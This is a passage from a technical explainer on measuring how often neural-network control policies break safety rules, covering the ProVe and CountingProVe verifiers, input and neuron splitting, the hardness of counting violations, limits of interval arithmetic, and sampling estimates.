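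Pore and colleagues compared the violating states with those visited over 1,000 episodes by plotting two of the inputs. The visited states lay roughly along a line. Most of the violating states had a low vertical coordinate and a medium to large target distance, and the policy rarely encountered them. We would expect this if many of the violating inputs were inconsistent. Such inputs could still matter if a software fault or an attacker corrupted one input without changing the others.

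A verifier could use interval arithmetic to remove some of the impossible inputs. For each sub-box, it would compute the range of distances that the coordinates allow. If that range didn't overlap the sub-box's distance interval, the sub-box would contain no real states, and the verifier could leave it out of both the violated volume and the total.

The violation rate of a policy with memory also depends on what the verifier assumes the memory contains. The boat's network has a layer of 32 units that carries information from one step to the next, but the property boxes in that study set ranges only for the 17 sensor and target inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses policies with memory and discusses its results in terms of feasible hidden states, meaning memory contents that can arise. It reports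 mean violation rates of about 1 per cent on a 4×4 navigation grid, 13 per cent on an 8×8 grid and under 1 per cent on a 16×16 grid.

### Six collision avoidance policies

The violation rate could help identify dangerous policies even if it isn't a probability. The most direct evidence comes from the ProVe paper's test on HorizontalCAS. Corsi and colleagues measured the violation rate on two properties, "if there is an intruder close on the left, never turn left" and the same rule for the right, and compared it with an estimated collision rate.

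| Policy | Violation rate (%) | Estimated collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50 | 14.21 |
| acas_40 | about 40 | 9.34 |
| acas_30 | about 30 | 8.22 |
| acas_20 | about 20 | 5.04 |
| acas_10 | about 10 | 3.71 |
| acas_05 | about 5 | 0.72 |
| acas_og | not given | 0.56 |

The first six policies all reached the maximum reward. The last one satisfies all 15 standard ACAS properties.

Corsi and colleagues got the collision figures by comparing each policy's choices with the correct actions in HorizontalCAS's large dataset of safety-critical situations, not from simulated flights. They don't explain how they converted wrong actions into collisions. A policy that turns towards a nearby intruder probably both breaks the property and disagrees with the dataset, so the two measures overlap somewhat by definition.

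The researchers chose the six policies from a large number with similar rewards, so that their violation rates fell in steps of about 10 points from 50 per cent to 4.8 per cent, the lowest rate they had. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, but choosing policies spread evenly over a wide range tends to raise a correlation. It could be much weaker in an ordinary batch of policies, most of which might have rates between 5 and 15 per cent.

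The matching order is still impressive, because six policies would fall into exactly the same order by both measures only once in 720 times if the measures were unrelated. Policies with the same reward differed by a factor of 20 in estimated collisions, so reward alone is a poor guide to collisions. But there is only one policy at each violation rate, so we can't tell how much estimated collisions might differ between two policies with a 30 per cent rate. The ratio of collisions to violation rate also ranges from about 0.14 to 0.37, so there is no fixed conversion between the two measures.

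Corsi and colleagues also note that the policy with the lowest violation rate did nearly as well as acas_og, with 0.72 per cent against 0.56. They take this as a sign that two simple rules can be almost as informative as 15 specialised ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because it has one policy on each side and no count of test cases.

### Safe rates during training

The 2020 paper tracked the safe rate through training in CartPole, robot navigation and the robot arm task, with five training runs for each. In all three, the safe rate started high, when the policies had learned almost nothing and tended to stay still or move around near their starting points. As the policies learned the task, the safe rate followed the success rate.

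The curves separated once the policies were good at the task. In navigation, the drop in safety described in the first section came around epoch 25,000. The robot arm behaved similarly. CartPole showed no such drop, which the researchers attribute to how little generalisation the task needs.

The ProVe paper repeated the navigation and robot arm experiments with computed bounds instead of sampled ones. It again found that late in training, policies with the same success rate had clearly different safe rates, and the average safe rate fell. This agreement matters because the first study's sampled bounds could have missed violations. But the same group ran both studies with the same training algorithm, Rainbow, so they don't show how common the late drop is elsewhere.

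The high safe rates at the start are a warning about the measure. The ProVe paper checks three rules for its navigation robot:

- If the target is in front and the sensors detect no obstacle, go straight.
- If there is an obstacle close on the left, never turn left.
- If there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right.

A policy that always goes straight satisfies all three rules over their entire boxes, so its safe rate would be 100 per cent even though it would drive into every wall ahead of it. The safe rate is informative only alongside a measure of success, and only about mistakes the rules cover.

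### Surgery and the aquatic drone

Pore and colleagues used the violation rate to compare two policies for a robot arm in a simulated kidney operation, where the arm has to grasp the fat covering the kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. They trained one policy with a penalty for leaving the safe workspace or touching an organ, and the other without it. They then checked 11 properties, each about one limit of the workspace.

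The average violation rate was 3.07 per cent with the penalty and 27.02 per cent without it. Both policies exposed about the same share of the tumour, 0.41 and 0.42 on the study's scale, so the penalty barely affected performance. The study reports one violation rate per policy and property and doesn't show how much the rates varied between training runs, but a ninefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

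Early policies are not always safe. In the same study, the policy trained with the penalty had an average violation rate of 39.31 per cent after 400 of about 800 epochs, which was higher than the rate for the finished policy trained without a penalty.

Three further policies were trained with penalties for only some of the limits. Their violation rates were zero on all but two of those limits, but they did badly on others. One policy broke none of the limits it was trained on, but it broke another limit on every input in that limit's box. Pore and colleagues suggest that improving one kind of behaviour may have pushed the arm into other unsafe positions, and say this needs more investigation.

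In the aquatic study, Marchesini and colleagues measured the five best policies from each of three training runs, all with success rates of around 95 per cent. For the rule about an obstacle on the left, the average violation rate was 9.3 per cent in one run, 5.3 in another and zero in the third. For the policies that set motor power directly, it was 1.3 per cent in all three runs. As in the ACAS test, policies with similar success rates could have very different violation rates.

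Some of the 9.3 per cent may not be dangerous, because the formula for this rule may be too strict.

### Starting near a violating input

The 2024 study tested more directly whether inputs that violate the rule lead to collisions. In its simpler task, Jumping World, an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid with obstacles. The agent receives its position with random noise, so its exact position within a cell is always uncertain. Because every move has a fixed result, the rule "never move towards a neighbouring obstacle" covers all collisions.

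Corsi and colleagues tested each of 25 policies for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, and none of them collided. ProVe still found violating inputs for every policy. The researchers then started new episodes close to those inputs and counted the collisions. They did the same for a TurtleBot 4 navigation task, using policies trained with the PPO and TD3 algorithms.

| Task | Ordinary collisions (%) | Violating share (%) | Collisions from nearby starts (%) |
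|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0 | 0.05–0.09 | 1.1–2.1 |
| Navigation, PPO | 1–2 | 0.8–2.8 | 17–23 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 1–2 | 1.0–6.5 | 12–34 |

The danger at these starting positions came from the individual policy's mistakes, not from features such as nearby obstacles that would make them difficult for any policy. When the researchers started four other navigation policies near the first policy's violating inputs, the collision rate was only 1 to 3 per cent, about the same as usual. Analysing one policy therefore cannot reveal another's failing region.

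The zero in the first row supports a weaker version of the upper-bound claim. If readings had been uniform over the verified boxes, a violating share of 0.05 per cent would have produced about 60 collisions in 120,000 actions. Even if only one action in ten took place next to an obstacle, we would expect six collisions. The policies evidently received violating inputs less often than they would have under uniform sampling. The Gaussian noise described in the paper may be part of the reason, since it puts most readings near the middle of a cell, while the verification covers the whole cell evenly.

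For two of the five PPO navigation policies, the ordinary collision rate was higher than the violation rate, the share of inputs that break the rule (2 against 1.4 per cent, and 1 against 0.8 per cent). This doesn't refute the claim either, because the collision rate is measured over test runs and the violation rate over inputs, and the differences are within the error margins. But it shows that the violation rate can't serve as an upper limit on collisions.

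The violating share poorly predicted how the PPO policies ranked by collision rate. The policy with the smallest share, 0.8 per cent, collided in 19 per cent of nearby starts, and the one with the largest, 2.8 per cent, collided in 21 per cent. The policy with the highest collision rate, 23 per cent, had a share of 1.4 per cent. Among the four TD3 policies, the collision rate rose with the share, from 12 per cent at a share of 1.0 per cent to 34 per cent at a share of 6.5 per cent. The ordinary collision rates are too close together to rank the policies. These results therefore only partly support the strong relationship in the ACAS table.

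The study also reports that larger networks had larger violating shares. In Jumping World the average rose from 0.09 per cent with two layers of 32 neurons to 0.20 per cent with six layers of 256. Bounds get looser as networks grow, so the verifier leaves more of the input box undecided. Counting undecided pieces as unsafe can therefore make a larger network appear worse, while leaving them out can make it appear better. The researchers rechecked rates below 1 per cent with ProVe or the exact solver Marabou, but they don't report undecided shares, so this effect may have distorted the comparison.

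### Averages over several properties

When there are several properties, the 2020 paper takes the plain average of their violation rates, which can hide a high rate for one of them. In the surgical results, the average of 3.07 per cent comes from 11 properties, nine of which had no violations. The other two had rates of 9.4 and 24.4 per cent, the higher one for the limit on the side of the spinal column. Pore and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose giving the properties different weights.

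A plain average also ignores the size of the boxes. Suppose one property covers half the input space and fails on 2 per cent of it, while another covers a separate 1 per cent of the space and fails on half of that. The average failure rate is 26 per cent, but the policy fails on only 2.9 per cent of the two boxes combined. Both figures are correct, but the first weights the properties equally and the second weights them by size, so it is better to report each property's rate separately.

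### How the box changes the rate

Even with a fixed policy, the violation rate also depends on which input box we choose. The toy rule fails on 25 per cent of the unit square. If we extend the range of $x_2$ to $[0,2]$, the added inputs are all safe, so the rate drops to 12.5 per cent. If we keep only the quarter of the square where $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and $x_2$ is at most 0.5, the rate rises to 75 per cent.

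The limits of the input box often come from a judgement about danger. Marchesini and colleagues counted an obstacle as near if its scaled distance was below 0.24 at the side or 0.35 in front, based on the distance the boat needs to turn away at full speed. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), a later aquatic study, gives an example box for a boat that is close to a coastline and must not move left. Doubling the "near" distance would add many easier cases and could lower the share of inputs that break the rule without making the boat safer. In CartPole, two of the inputs are speeds with no upper limit, so someone has to choose cut-offs before the box has a finite volume.

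The violation rate also depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. If the toy network received $x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$ and took the square root first, it would choose the same actions in the same situations, but its violation rate over the new inputs would be 8.3 per cent rather than 25. Violation rates are therefore comparable only between policies with the same inputs, scaling and property boxes.

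### How bad is each violation?

The share of volume counts all violations equally, so a boat that turns slightly towards an obstacle counts as much as one that turns hard into it. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, propose verdicts with more than two levels. An analyst sorts the actions into nested groups, such as safe actions inside a larger group that also includes tolerable ones. The verifier then computes bounds on every action's score and lists the actions that could score highest. If all the listed actions are safe, the verdict is "safe". If the list also includes tolerable actions but nothing worse, the verdict is "abstract safe".

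Their example has five actions, of which 2, 3 and 5 are safe, 1 is tolerable and 4 is unsafe. Over one box of inputs, only actions 2 and 5 can score highest, so the policy is safe there. If the third input may vary more widely, the bounds become

$$[0.8,7.4],\quad[3.5,15.5],\quad[3.4,6.7],\quad[-11,-0.5],\quad[3.2,18.2].$$

Action 4 can never have the highest score, because its score is always negative and action 2 always scores at least 3.5. Any of the other four actions might have the highest score. An ordinary check would leave this box undecided, but the graded check proves that the policy never chooses an action worse than the tolerable one in this box.

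Marzari and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulated robot that follows a person around a building. When the person walks towards it, the safe response is to back away quickly, and backing away slowly while turning is tolerable. A patch of bright light and slight noise on the camera image each led to tolerable behaviour, while a sensor fault led to unsafe behaviour. A pass-or-fail check would have marked all three as failures.

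Each grade applies to a whole set of inputs, so it doesn't measure how common each kind of failure is. With input splitting, a verifier could grade each sub-box and add up the volumes separately, giving one share for tolerable actions and another for severe ones. In the five-action example, Marzari and colleagues located the part of the box where the tolerable action wins, and it was small. The analyst still has to decide which actions are tolerable, and the same action may be harmless in one part of a large box and dangerous in another.

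## Why the number of pieces explodes

Narrower limits on the violation rate require smaller sub-boxes, and the number of sub-boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of $n$ inputs $k$ times produces $2^{kn}$ sub-boxes. Reaching a precision floor of 0.01 takes seven halvings, which produces about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ sub-boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 1.9 × 10²⁵ for the twelve inputs of ProVe's navigation policy.

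With a floor of ε and $n$ inputs, the grid has about $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ cells. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit on splits for the tool ε-ProVe. For a fixed number of inputs, ProVe's complexity is only a power of $1/\varepsilon$, although Corsi and colleagues describe it as exponential in ε. It grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving ε multiplies the number of cells by 32 with five inputs and by 4,096 with twelve.

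### Only cells near a tie stay undecided

ProVe never builds the full grid, because it stops splitting a sub-box once it has a verdict. With good bounds, only the sub-boxes close to the surface where two scores tie stay undecided.

Dividing the grid into columns that run along one input's direction gives an estimate of the number of undecided cells. There are $2^{k(n-1)}$ columns, each $2^k$ cells long. If the tie surface passes through each column once, it crosses one or a few cells there, so roughly $2^{k(n-1)}$ cells stay undecided. For two inputs, this number doubles with every round. The toy network came close to that, with 8, 18 and 38 undecided cells in successive rounds.

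The table compares the two counts after seven halvings. The last column assumes a very fast machine that checks a billion sub-boxes a second.

| Inputs | Full grid | Cells near the tie surface | Time for the cells near the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 128 | under a microsecond |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 0.3 seconds |
| 9 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 12 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 4.8 million years |

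Skipping the settled cells saves a factor of $2^k$, here 128, however many inputs there are. This is the same as removing one input, which helps a lot when a network has two inputs but still leaves eleven when it has twelve. Memory runs out even sooner. After three halvings of each of the twelve inputs, about 8.6 billion cells would be undecided. At 96 bytes each, they would take up more than 800 GB, and each would still span an eighth of every input's range.

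Yet Corsi and colleagues report that ProVe checked the twelve-input policy in an acceptable time, with the floor set to the laser's precision. ProVe must therefore have decided most of the box long before the pieces shrank to the floor. One likely reason is that a rule holding almost everywhere has only a small tie surface. Another is that some readings may hardly affect the decision.

### Loose bounds thicken the layer

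Overestimation leaves cells undecided even when the tie surface doesn't cross them. Let $d$ be the difference between the two scores. Suppose that on a cell of side $h$ the computed bounds on $d$ have width $Kh$, and that $d$ changes at rate $g$ as we move along a column. The bounds then include zero over a stretch of the column about $Kh/g$ long, which is $K/g$ cells. The number of undecided cells becomes

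$$\frac{K}{g}\,2^{k(n-1)}.$$

In the toy network, plain intervals give $K=5$ near the tie line, and the difference $2x_2-x_1$ changes at rate 2 along $x_2$. This predicts $5/2=2.5$ undecided cells per column, or 40 in a 16-column grid, and the actual count was 38. Symbolic bounds give $K=3$, which predicts 24 undecided cells, and the actual count was 23.

The product of row sums in the width formula is an upper bound on $K$. Each extra layer adds a factor to this product, and larger weights make the factors larger, so both can increase the number of pieces. In the earlier example of a network shaped like ACAS Xu, the product was about 7,800. If $K$ were that large and $g$ were 1, the undecided layer would be 7,800 cells thick. A column doesn't have that many cells until the thirteenth halving, so until then the layer would fill the whole box and the number of pieces would grow as $2^{kn}$.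 Trained networks usually need far fewer pieces, because inactive neurons pass on no width.

We can also ask how many undecided cells there are by the time they cover only a share $u$ of the box. Since $u$ is about $K/(g\,2^k)$, the answer is

$$\frac{(K/g)^n}{u^{\,n-1}}.$$

Bounds that are twice as tight therefore cut the work by a factor of 32 with five inputs and 4,096 with twelve. But exact bounds can't bring $K/g$ below 1, because the true range of $d$ on a cell is at least as wide as the change in $d$ along one side of the cell. Even with exact bounds, splitting until the undecided share falls to 1 per cent would leave about 10⁸ cells with five inputs and 10²² with twelve.

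### Cutting only the inputs that matter

If the choice between two actions depends on just three of twelve readings, the verifier can split only those three. Halving each of the three seven times would leave about 16,000 cells near the surface, instead of the 10²³ left by halving all twelve. A verifier that cuts every input in turn loses this advantage, so choosing which input to cut matters more as the number of inputs grows.

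Marzari and colleagues measured how the choice of cut affects running time in ε-ProVe, which estimates each sub-box's output range from sampled points. On one ACAS Xu network, cutting the widest input took 29 or 39 seconds, depending on where they placed the cut, while cutting a random input took between four and five minutes. On a navigation policy with 22 inputs, cutting the widest input took 81 or 102 seconds, while random cuts didn't finish within five minutes. The fastest method, which chose the input and position that best separated safe samples from violating ones, took 27 seconds on the ACAS Xu network and 75 on the policy. These results agree with Corsi's thesis, which favoured the widest input, rather than with the 2020 paper, which found no significant difference.

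The researchers also limited each piece to 18 cuts. Since there are 22 inputs, at least four keep their full range in every piece. The tool can still reach verdicts on such large pieces, partly because sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones. But they can be narrower, so the verdicts aren't proofs.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Neurify, by Wang and colleagues, avoids dependence on the number of inputs by splitting the box on an unstable neuron. It picks one of the unstable neurons with the most influence on the output and separates the inputs that make that neuron's sum positive from those that don't. The neuron is linear in both cases, so it no longer needs the two bounding lines that caused the overestimation.

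A linear solver then searches each case for a failing input. If neither case has one, the property is proved. If the solver returns a candidate, Neurify runs the network on it to check whether it fails. If it doesn't, the relaxation was still too loose, and Neurify splits on another neuron.

Splitting on $m$ unstable neurons takes at most $2^m$ pieces, however many inputs there are. The TurtleBot policy from the first section has nine inputs and 32 neurons, so splitting on neurons takes at most 4.3 × 10⁹ pieces, while halving each input seven times gives 9.2 × 10¹⁸ cells. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 neurons, the same calculation gives 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces and 3.4 × 10¹⁰ cells. Neither method usually comes near its maximum, but the figures are consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that splitting inputs worked slightly better than splitting on neurons for ACAS Xu and much worse for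 images.

Wang and colleagues compared input splitting with neuron splitting on digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs, using the same linear relaxation for both. Neuron splitting settled up to 65 per cent more cases within ten minutes. On a larger convolutional network, adding neuron splitting to linear relaxation reduced the unfinished cases from 58 to 12 out of 100 when each pixel could change by up to 5 brightness levels, but only from 100 to 90 when it could change by up to 10.

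The amount of computation now grows with the number of neurons. For three digit-recognition networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 neurons, 0, 35 and 137 of 500 checks were unfinished after an hour each. Networks that detect malicious phone apps had 21, 41 and 176 unfinished checks for 100, 210 and 400 neurons. These networks have 545,334 inputs, but the property being checked allowed only the app's permissions to change.

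Splitting on neurons also makes the violation rate harder to calculate, as explained earlier.

### Deciding and counting are both hard

Complexity theory explains why none of these methods removes the exponential growth in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in this class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly in all cases, and most researchers expect that none exists.

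*Reluplex* claimed that deciding whether a ReLU network has any failing input is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out flaws in the original proofs but accepts the claim. The later version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), repairs the proofs and shows that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

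The hardness proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and we have to make every clause true. Take the formula

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } A \text{ or not } B \text{ or } C).$$

Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not $A$" becomes $1-a$. For each clause, add the three values, call the sum $s$ and compute $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$. The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding the two clauses gives

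$$y=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-c-1).$$

Now suppose a policy gives its forbidden action a score of $y$ and its allowed action a constant score of 1.5. The policy breaks the rule exactly when $y=2$, meaning both clauses are true. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the policy breaks the rule on six of the eight inputs, a violation rate of 75 per cent. The same construction works for any number of clauses. A fast way to find out whether a policy has a failing input would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

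The translation also preserves the count, because each satisfying assignment matches exactly one violating input. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove that counting the violations is #P-complete. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and its hardest problems are called #P-complete. Valiant showed in 1979 that counting 3-SAT solutions is one of them. The one-to-one match is essential because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't always #P-complete.

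The match assumes that inputs are exactly 0 or 1. If they can take values in between, setting them all to 0.5 makes every clause sum equal 1.5 and breaks the rule, even when the formula has no solution. The 2021 paper fixes this gap in the original proof. One fix is to subtract from $y$ a large enough multiple of each input's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that every input that breaks the rule rounds to a solution to the formula.

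Measuring volume doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If the network first pushes each input to 0 or 1 with a steep ramp around 0.5, each solution accounts for $1/2^n$ of the box's volume, apart from very thin strips. We could then calculate the number of solutions from the exact violation rate.

Even estimating the count is hard if the error must be proportional to the true count. Marzari and colleagues note in their ε-ProVe paper that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the true count unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would also decide whether any violation exists. This doesn't rule out estimates that are off by, say, one percentage point.

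### What this means for a trained policy

These results concern the worst case. They imply that no verifier is guaranteed to be fast on every network, whatever its bounds or hardware, and that a simple architecture alone doesn't make a network easy to check. They don't show that any particular trained policy is hard to verify, since training doesn't normally produce networks that encode logic puzzles. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, took *Reluplex* days to check, but the best current tools check them quickly.

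The proof also needs a new input for every variable, so it has little bearing on policies with a small, fixed number of inputs. With five inputs and 128 values for each, we could run the network on all 3.4 × 10¹⁰ combinations, and the time would grow only in proportion to the size of the network. That would give the exact count for those combinations, though it would prove nothing about inputs that fall between them.

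### The exact counter

In the #DNN-Verification paper, Marzari and colleagues also present an algorithm that counts violations exactly. It asks a verifier up to two questions about each sub-box:

1. Does any input break the rule? If not, the whole sub-box is safe.
2. Does any input satisfy the rule? If not, the whole sub-box is violating.

If the answer to both is yes, the algorithm splits the sub-box in half and repeats the process on each half. The verifier must be complete, so overestimation never causes a split. But each question is an NP-complete problem, and the number of questions still grows with the size of the tie surface.

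Marzari and colleagues' counter used BaB, a verifier from 2018. It took 196, 210 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On three networks with five inputs and one network with ten, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. This is unsurprising because, by the surface estimate, halving each input's range ten times (enough for three decimal places) gives about a thousand cells near the surface with two inputs and about 10¹² with five.

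For two inputs, the counter is a slow way to get the number. The paper's main experiments use a resolution of three decimals, which makes about a million input combinations. Running these small networks on all of them takes roughly a billion multiplications, or about a second on an ordinary computer. The counter takes hours longer, which is worthwhile only if it proves something about the values between the grid points.

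The counts may not be quite exact either. For the same three networks, the violation rates in the counting paper are 20.78, 55.22 and 68.05 per cent, and the exact safe rates in the ε-ProVe paper are 79.1, 44.46 and 31.72 per cent. The pairs add up to 99.88, 99.68 and 99.77 per cent rather than 100. Pieces left over at the precision floor would explain the difference, though neither paper mentions this.

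The counter also reached the 24-hour limit on all 34 ACAS Xu networks that the researchers tested on property 2. The number of pieces can't be the only reason, because one of these networks, 3_3, satisfies the property. The counter would have finished there as soon as its first check found no violations, but that check didn't finish within a day. In the same paper, α,β-CROWN completes the check in 74 seconds. A newer verifier would speed up the counter, but it would still have to check every piece. Marzari and colleagues' own solution, CountingProVe, estimates the rate by random sampling.

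### A limit on interval bounds, and how splitting avoids it

Could we instead train networks that are easy for interval arithmetic? Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that there is a limit to this even with one input. Take three points, −2, 0 and 2, and ask for a network $f$ that is negative around the outer two and positive around the middle one. Their result is that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or weights, allows plain interval arithmetic to prove all of the following for every $\epsilon<1$:

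$$f<0 \text{ on } [-2-\epsilon,-2+\epsilon],\quad f>0 \text{ on } [-\epsilon,\epsilon],\quad f<0 \text{ on } [2-\epsilon,2+\epsilon].$$

The underlying theorem is more general. Suppose a ReLU network gives the same output $y$ at every point of a closed, bounded, non-empty set $N$, and let $H$ be the smallest box that contains $N$. Then there is a box $M$ inside $H$, away from its edges, for which the computed output interval contains $y$. (If $H$ has no width in some direction, $M$ has none there either.)

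In the three-point case, $f$ changes sign at −1 and 1, so it must be zero at both. By the theorem, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 then has computed bounds that include zero, so interval arithmetic can't prove that $f$ is positive on that interval, even though it is.

Networks with the right signs do exist. One is

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $1-|x|$. On $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$, each ReLU ranges over $[0,\epsilon]$, so plain intervals give $[1-2\epsilon,\,1]$. This proves that $f$ is positive only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.5.

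A policy has this pattern whenever it should turn for an obstacle in the middle of its view but not for one at either side. Here $f$ is the score for turning minus the score for going straight.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie two units apart, their required outputs alternate between 1 and −1, and the network must give the correct sign everywhere within a distance $\alpha$ of each point, where $0<\alpha\le1$. Plain interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any such network if there are $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points. With $\alpha=0.5$, the impossibility begins at nine points.

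Both results concern a single interval calculation for each whole region, so they don't apply once a region is split. In the example, one cut at zero is enough. The first ReLU is always zero on $[-\epsilon,0]$, and the second is always zero on $[0,\epsilon]$. The bounds on both halves are therefore $[1-\epsilon,\,1]$, which proves that $f$ is positive for every $\epsilon<1$.

The same holds for any ReLU network that is positive on $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. The network has a minimum $\mu>0$ there, and the overestimation on a piece of width $h$ is at most $Kh$ for some fixed $K$. Once $h$ is below $\mu/K$, every piece has a positive lower bound, so fewer than $2\epsilon K/\mu+2$ equal pieces are enough. In the example, $\mu$ shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ approaches 1, so this bound goes to infinity, although the example never needs more than two pieces.

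## Estimating the share by sampling

The hardness results in the previous section apply to exact counts and to estimates with error proportional to the true count. They don't rule out estimating the share to within a fixed amount. The simplest way to do this is to draw random points from the property's box, run the policy on each, and measure the share that break the rule.

If $k$ of $n$ independent, uniformly drawn points break the rule, the estimate of the violation rate $r$ is $\hat r=k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, limits the chance of a large error:

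$$P\big(|\hat r-r|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The margin of error does not depend on how many inputs the policy has, whether two or 22. At 99 per cent confidence, it is ±1.63 percentage points with 10,000 sampled points and ±0.16 with a million.

For the toy network, splitting works better than sampling. Eight rounds of splitting take 2,489 interval calculations and give limits on the share about one percentage point apart. Sampling needs about 106,000 points for an equally narrow interval, which still has up to a 1 per cent chance of missing the true share. With twelve inputs, sampling still needs about 106,000 points, but splitting until 1 per cent of the box is undecided could leave some 10²² cells.

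Marzari and colleagues used plain sampling as a reference when they tested ε-ProVe. On ACAS Xu network 2_7, a million points gave a safe rate of 97.35 per cent for property 2 in half a second. The violation rate is therefore about 2.65 per cent, and Hoeffding's inequality puts it between 2.49 and 2.81 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. (The inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near one half. At a rate this low, the usual normal approximation gives 2.61 to 2.69.)

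Sampling also avoids two problems from earlier sections. It runs the network itself, so the result includes rounding errors, provided that the test uses the same software and hardware as the machine. We can also draw the points independently from a representative record of the machine's readings instead of uniformly. The same formula then bounds the probability of a violation under the conditions the record represents, which a share of volume doesn't give.

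But the estimate doesn't show where the failures are, and it proves nothing about any particular region. If none of a million points fails, we can say with 99 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 4.6 in a million, but not that it is zero. Ninety-nine times out of 100, a million samples would miss a failing region that fills a hundred-millionth of the volume. Rare failures also take many samples to measure, with about 660 million points needed to estimate a rate of one in a million to within a tenth of its value.

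### Sampled bounds for each sub-box

Corsi and colleagues' 2020 semi-formal method combines sampling with splitting to find where a policy fails. It draws $n$ points from each sub-box, runs the network on them, and uses the lowest and highest value of each score as its bounds. If the scores' ranges overlap, it splits the sub-box and samples again.

Sampled bounds are never wider than the true output range. In one test on a whole input box, 20 samples gave a range of width 0.0063, and ten million gave 0.0091. The true width may be slightly larger than 0.0091, because that figure also comes from samples. Neurify's bounds had a width of 11, about 1,200 times the width from ten million samples.

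The 20 samples covered about 70 per cent of the reference width. They would have covered about 90 per cent on average if the score rose evenly with a single input. When a score depends on many inputs, its extremes often lie near corners of the box, where few samples fall. With five inputs, only about one random point in 100,000 is within a tenth of the box's width of a given corner in every direction. Finding the extremes can therefore take far more samples as the number of inputs grows, although estimating a share does not.

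On three ACAS Xu properties, the semi-formal method's safe rates were within one percentage point of Neurify's, and Corsi and colleagues report that it was 726, 400 and 456 per cent faster. Neurify took 363, 240 and 274 seconds, so the semi-formal method took roughly 44 to 60 seconds per property, depending on whether "400 per cent faster" means four or five times as fast. They also compared it with counting failures in simulation, but not with uniform sampling over the box, which would have been the natural baseline for estimating a rate.

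Bounds that are too narrow can't prove a property. For example, in the policy from the section on splitting, the forbidden action wins only when $x$ is between 0.495 and 0.505. Twenty uniform samples from $[0,1]$ all miss that strip with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82 per cent. When they do, the forbidden action's sampled maximum stays below the other action's score, and the method declares the whole box safe. If the samples miss a small safe part of a box, the method can also wrongly declare the box violated. Corsi and colleagues accept this and present the rates as indicators for comparing policies, not as proofs.

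### CountingProVe

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues proposed CountingProVe, which adds a stated confidence. Instead of covering the whole box, it follows a random path down to one small piece, counts the violations there and scales the result back up. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw points from the current box and keep those that break the rule.
2. Find the median of these points along one input, and cut the box there, so that about half the violations lie on each side.
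3. Keep one side, chosen by a fair coin, and discard the other.
4. After $s$ cuts, use an exact counter to find the violation rate $r_{\text{piece}}$ of the piece that remains.
5. Scale up to get an estimate for the original box.

If cut $i$ keeps a share $\alpha_i$ of the volume, the estimate is

$$\hat r=2^{\,s-\beta}\; r_{\text{piece}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i .$$

The product converts the rate in the piece into a share of the original volume. The factor $2^s$ makes up for the discarded violations, and $2^{-\beta}$ lowers the result slightly as a safety margin.

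The toy network shows why the median matters. Its violations fill the triangle $x_1>2x_2$, a quarter of the box, and the median of $x_1$ over this triangle is about 0.707. If we cut there and ignore $\beta$, both sides give the correct estimate. The left side has a violation rate of 17.7 per cent, which gives $2\times0.177\times0.707=0.25$, and the right side has a rate of 42.7 per cent, which gives $2\times0.427\times0.293=0.25$. If we cut at 0.5 instead, the left side gives 0.125 and the right side gives 0.375. The average is still 0.25, but a single run is off by half the true share.

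The average stays correct wherever the cuts fall, because each violating point survives all $s$ coin tosses with probability $2^{-s}$. Including the safety factor, the expected value of $\hat r$ is $2^{-\beta}r$. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$. With $c=2^{\beta}$,

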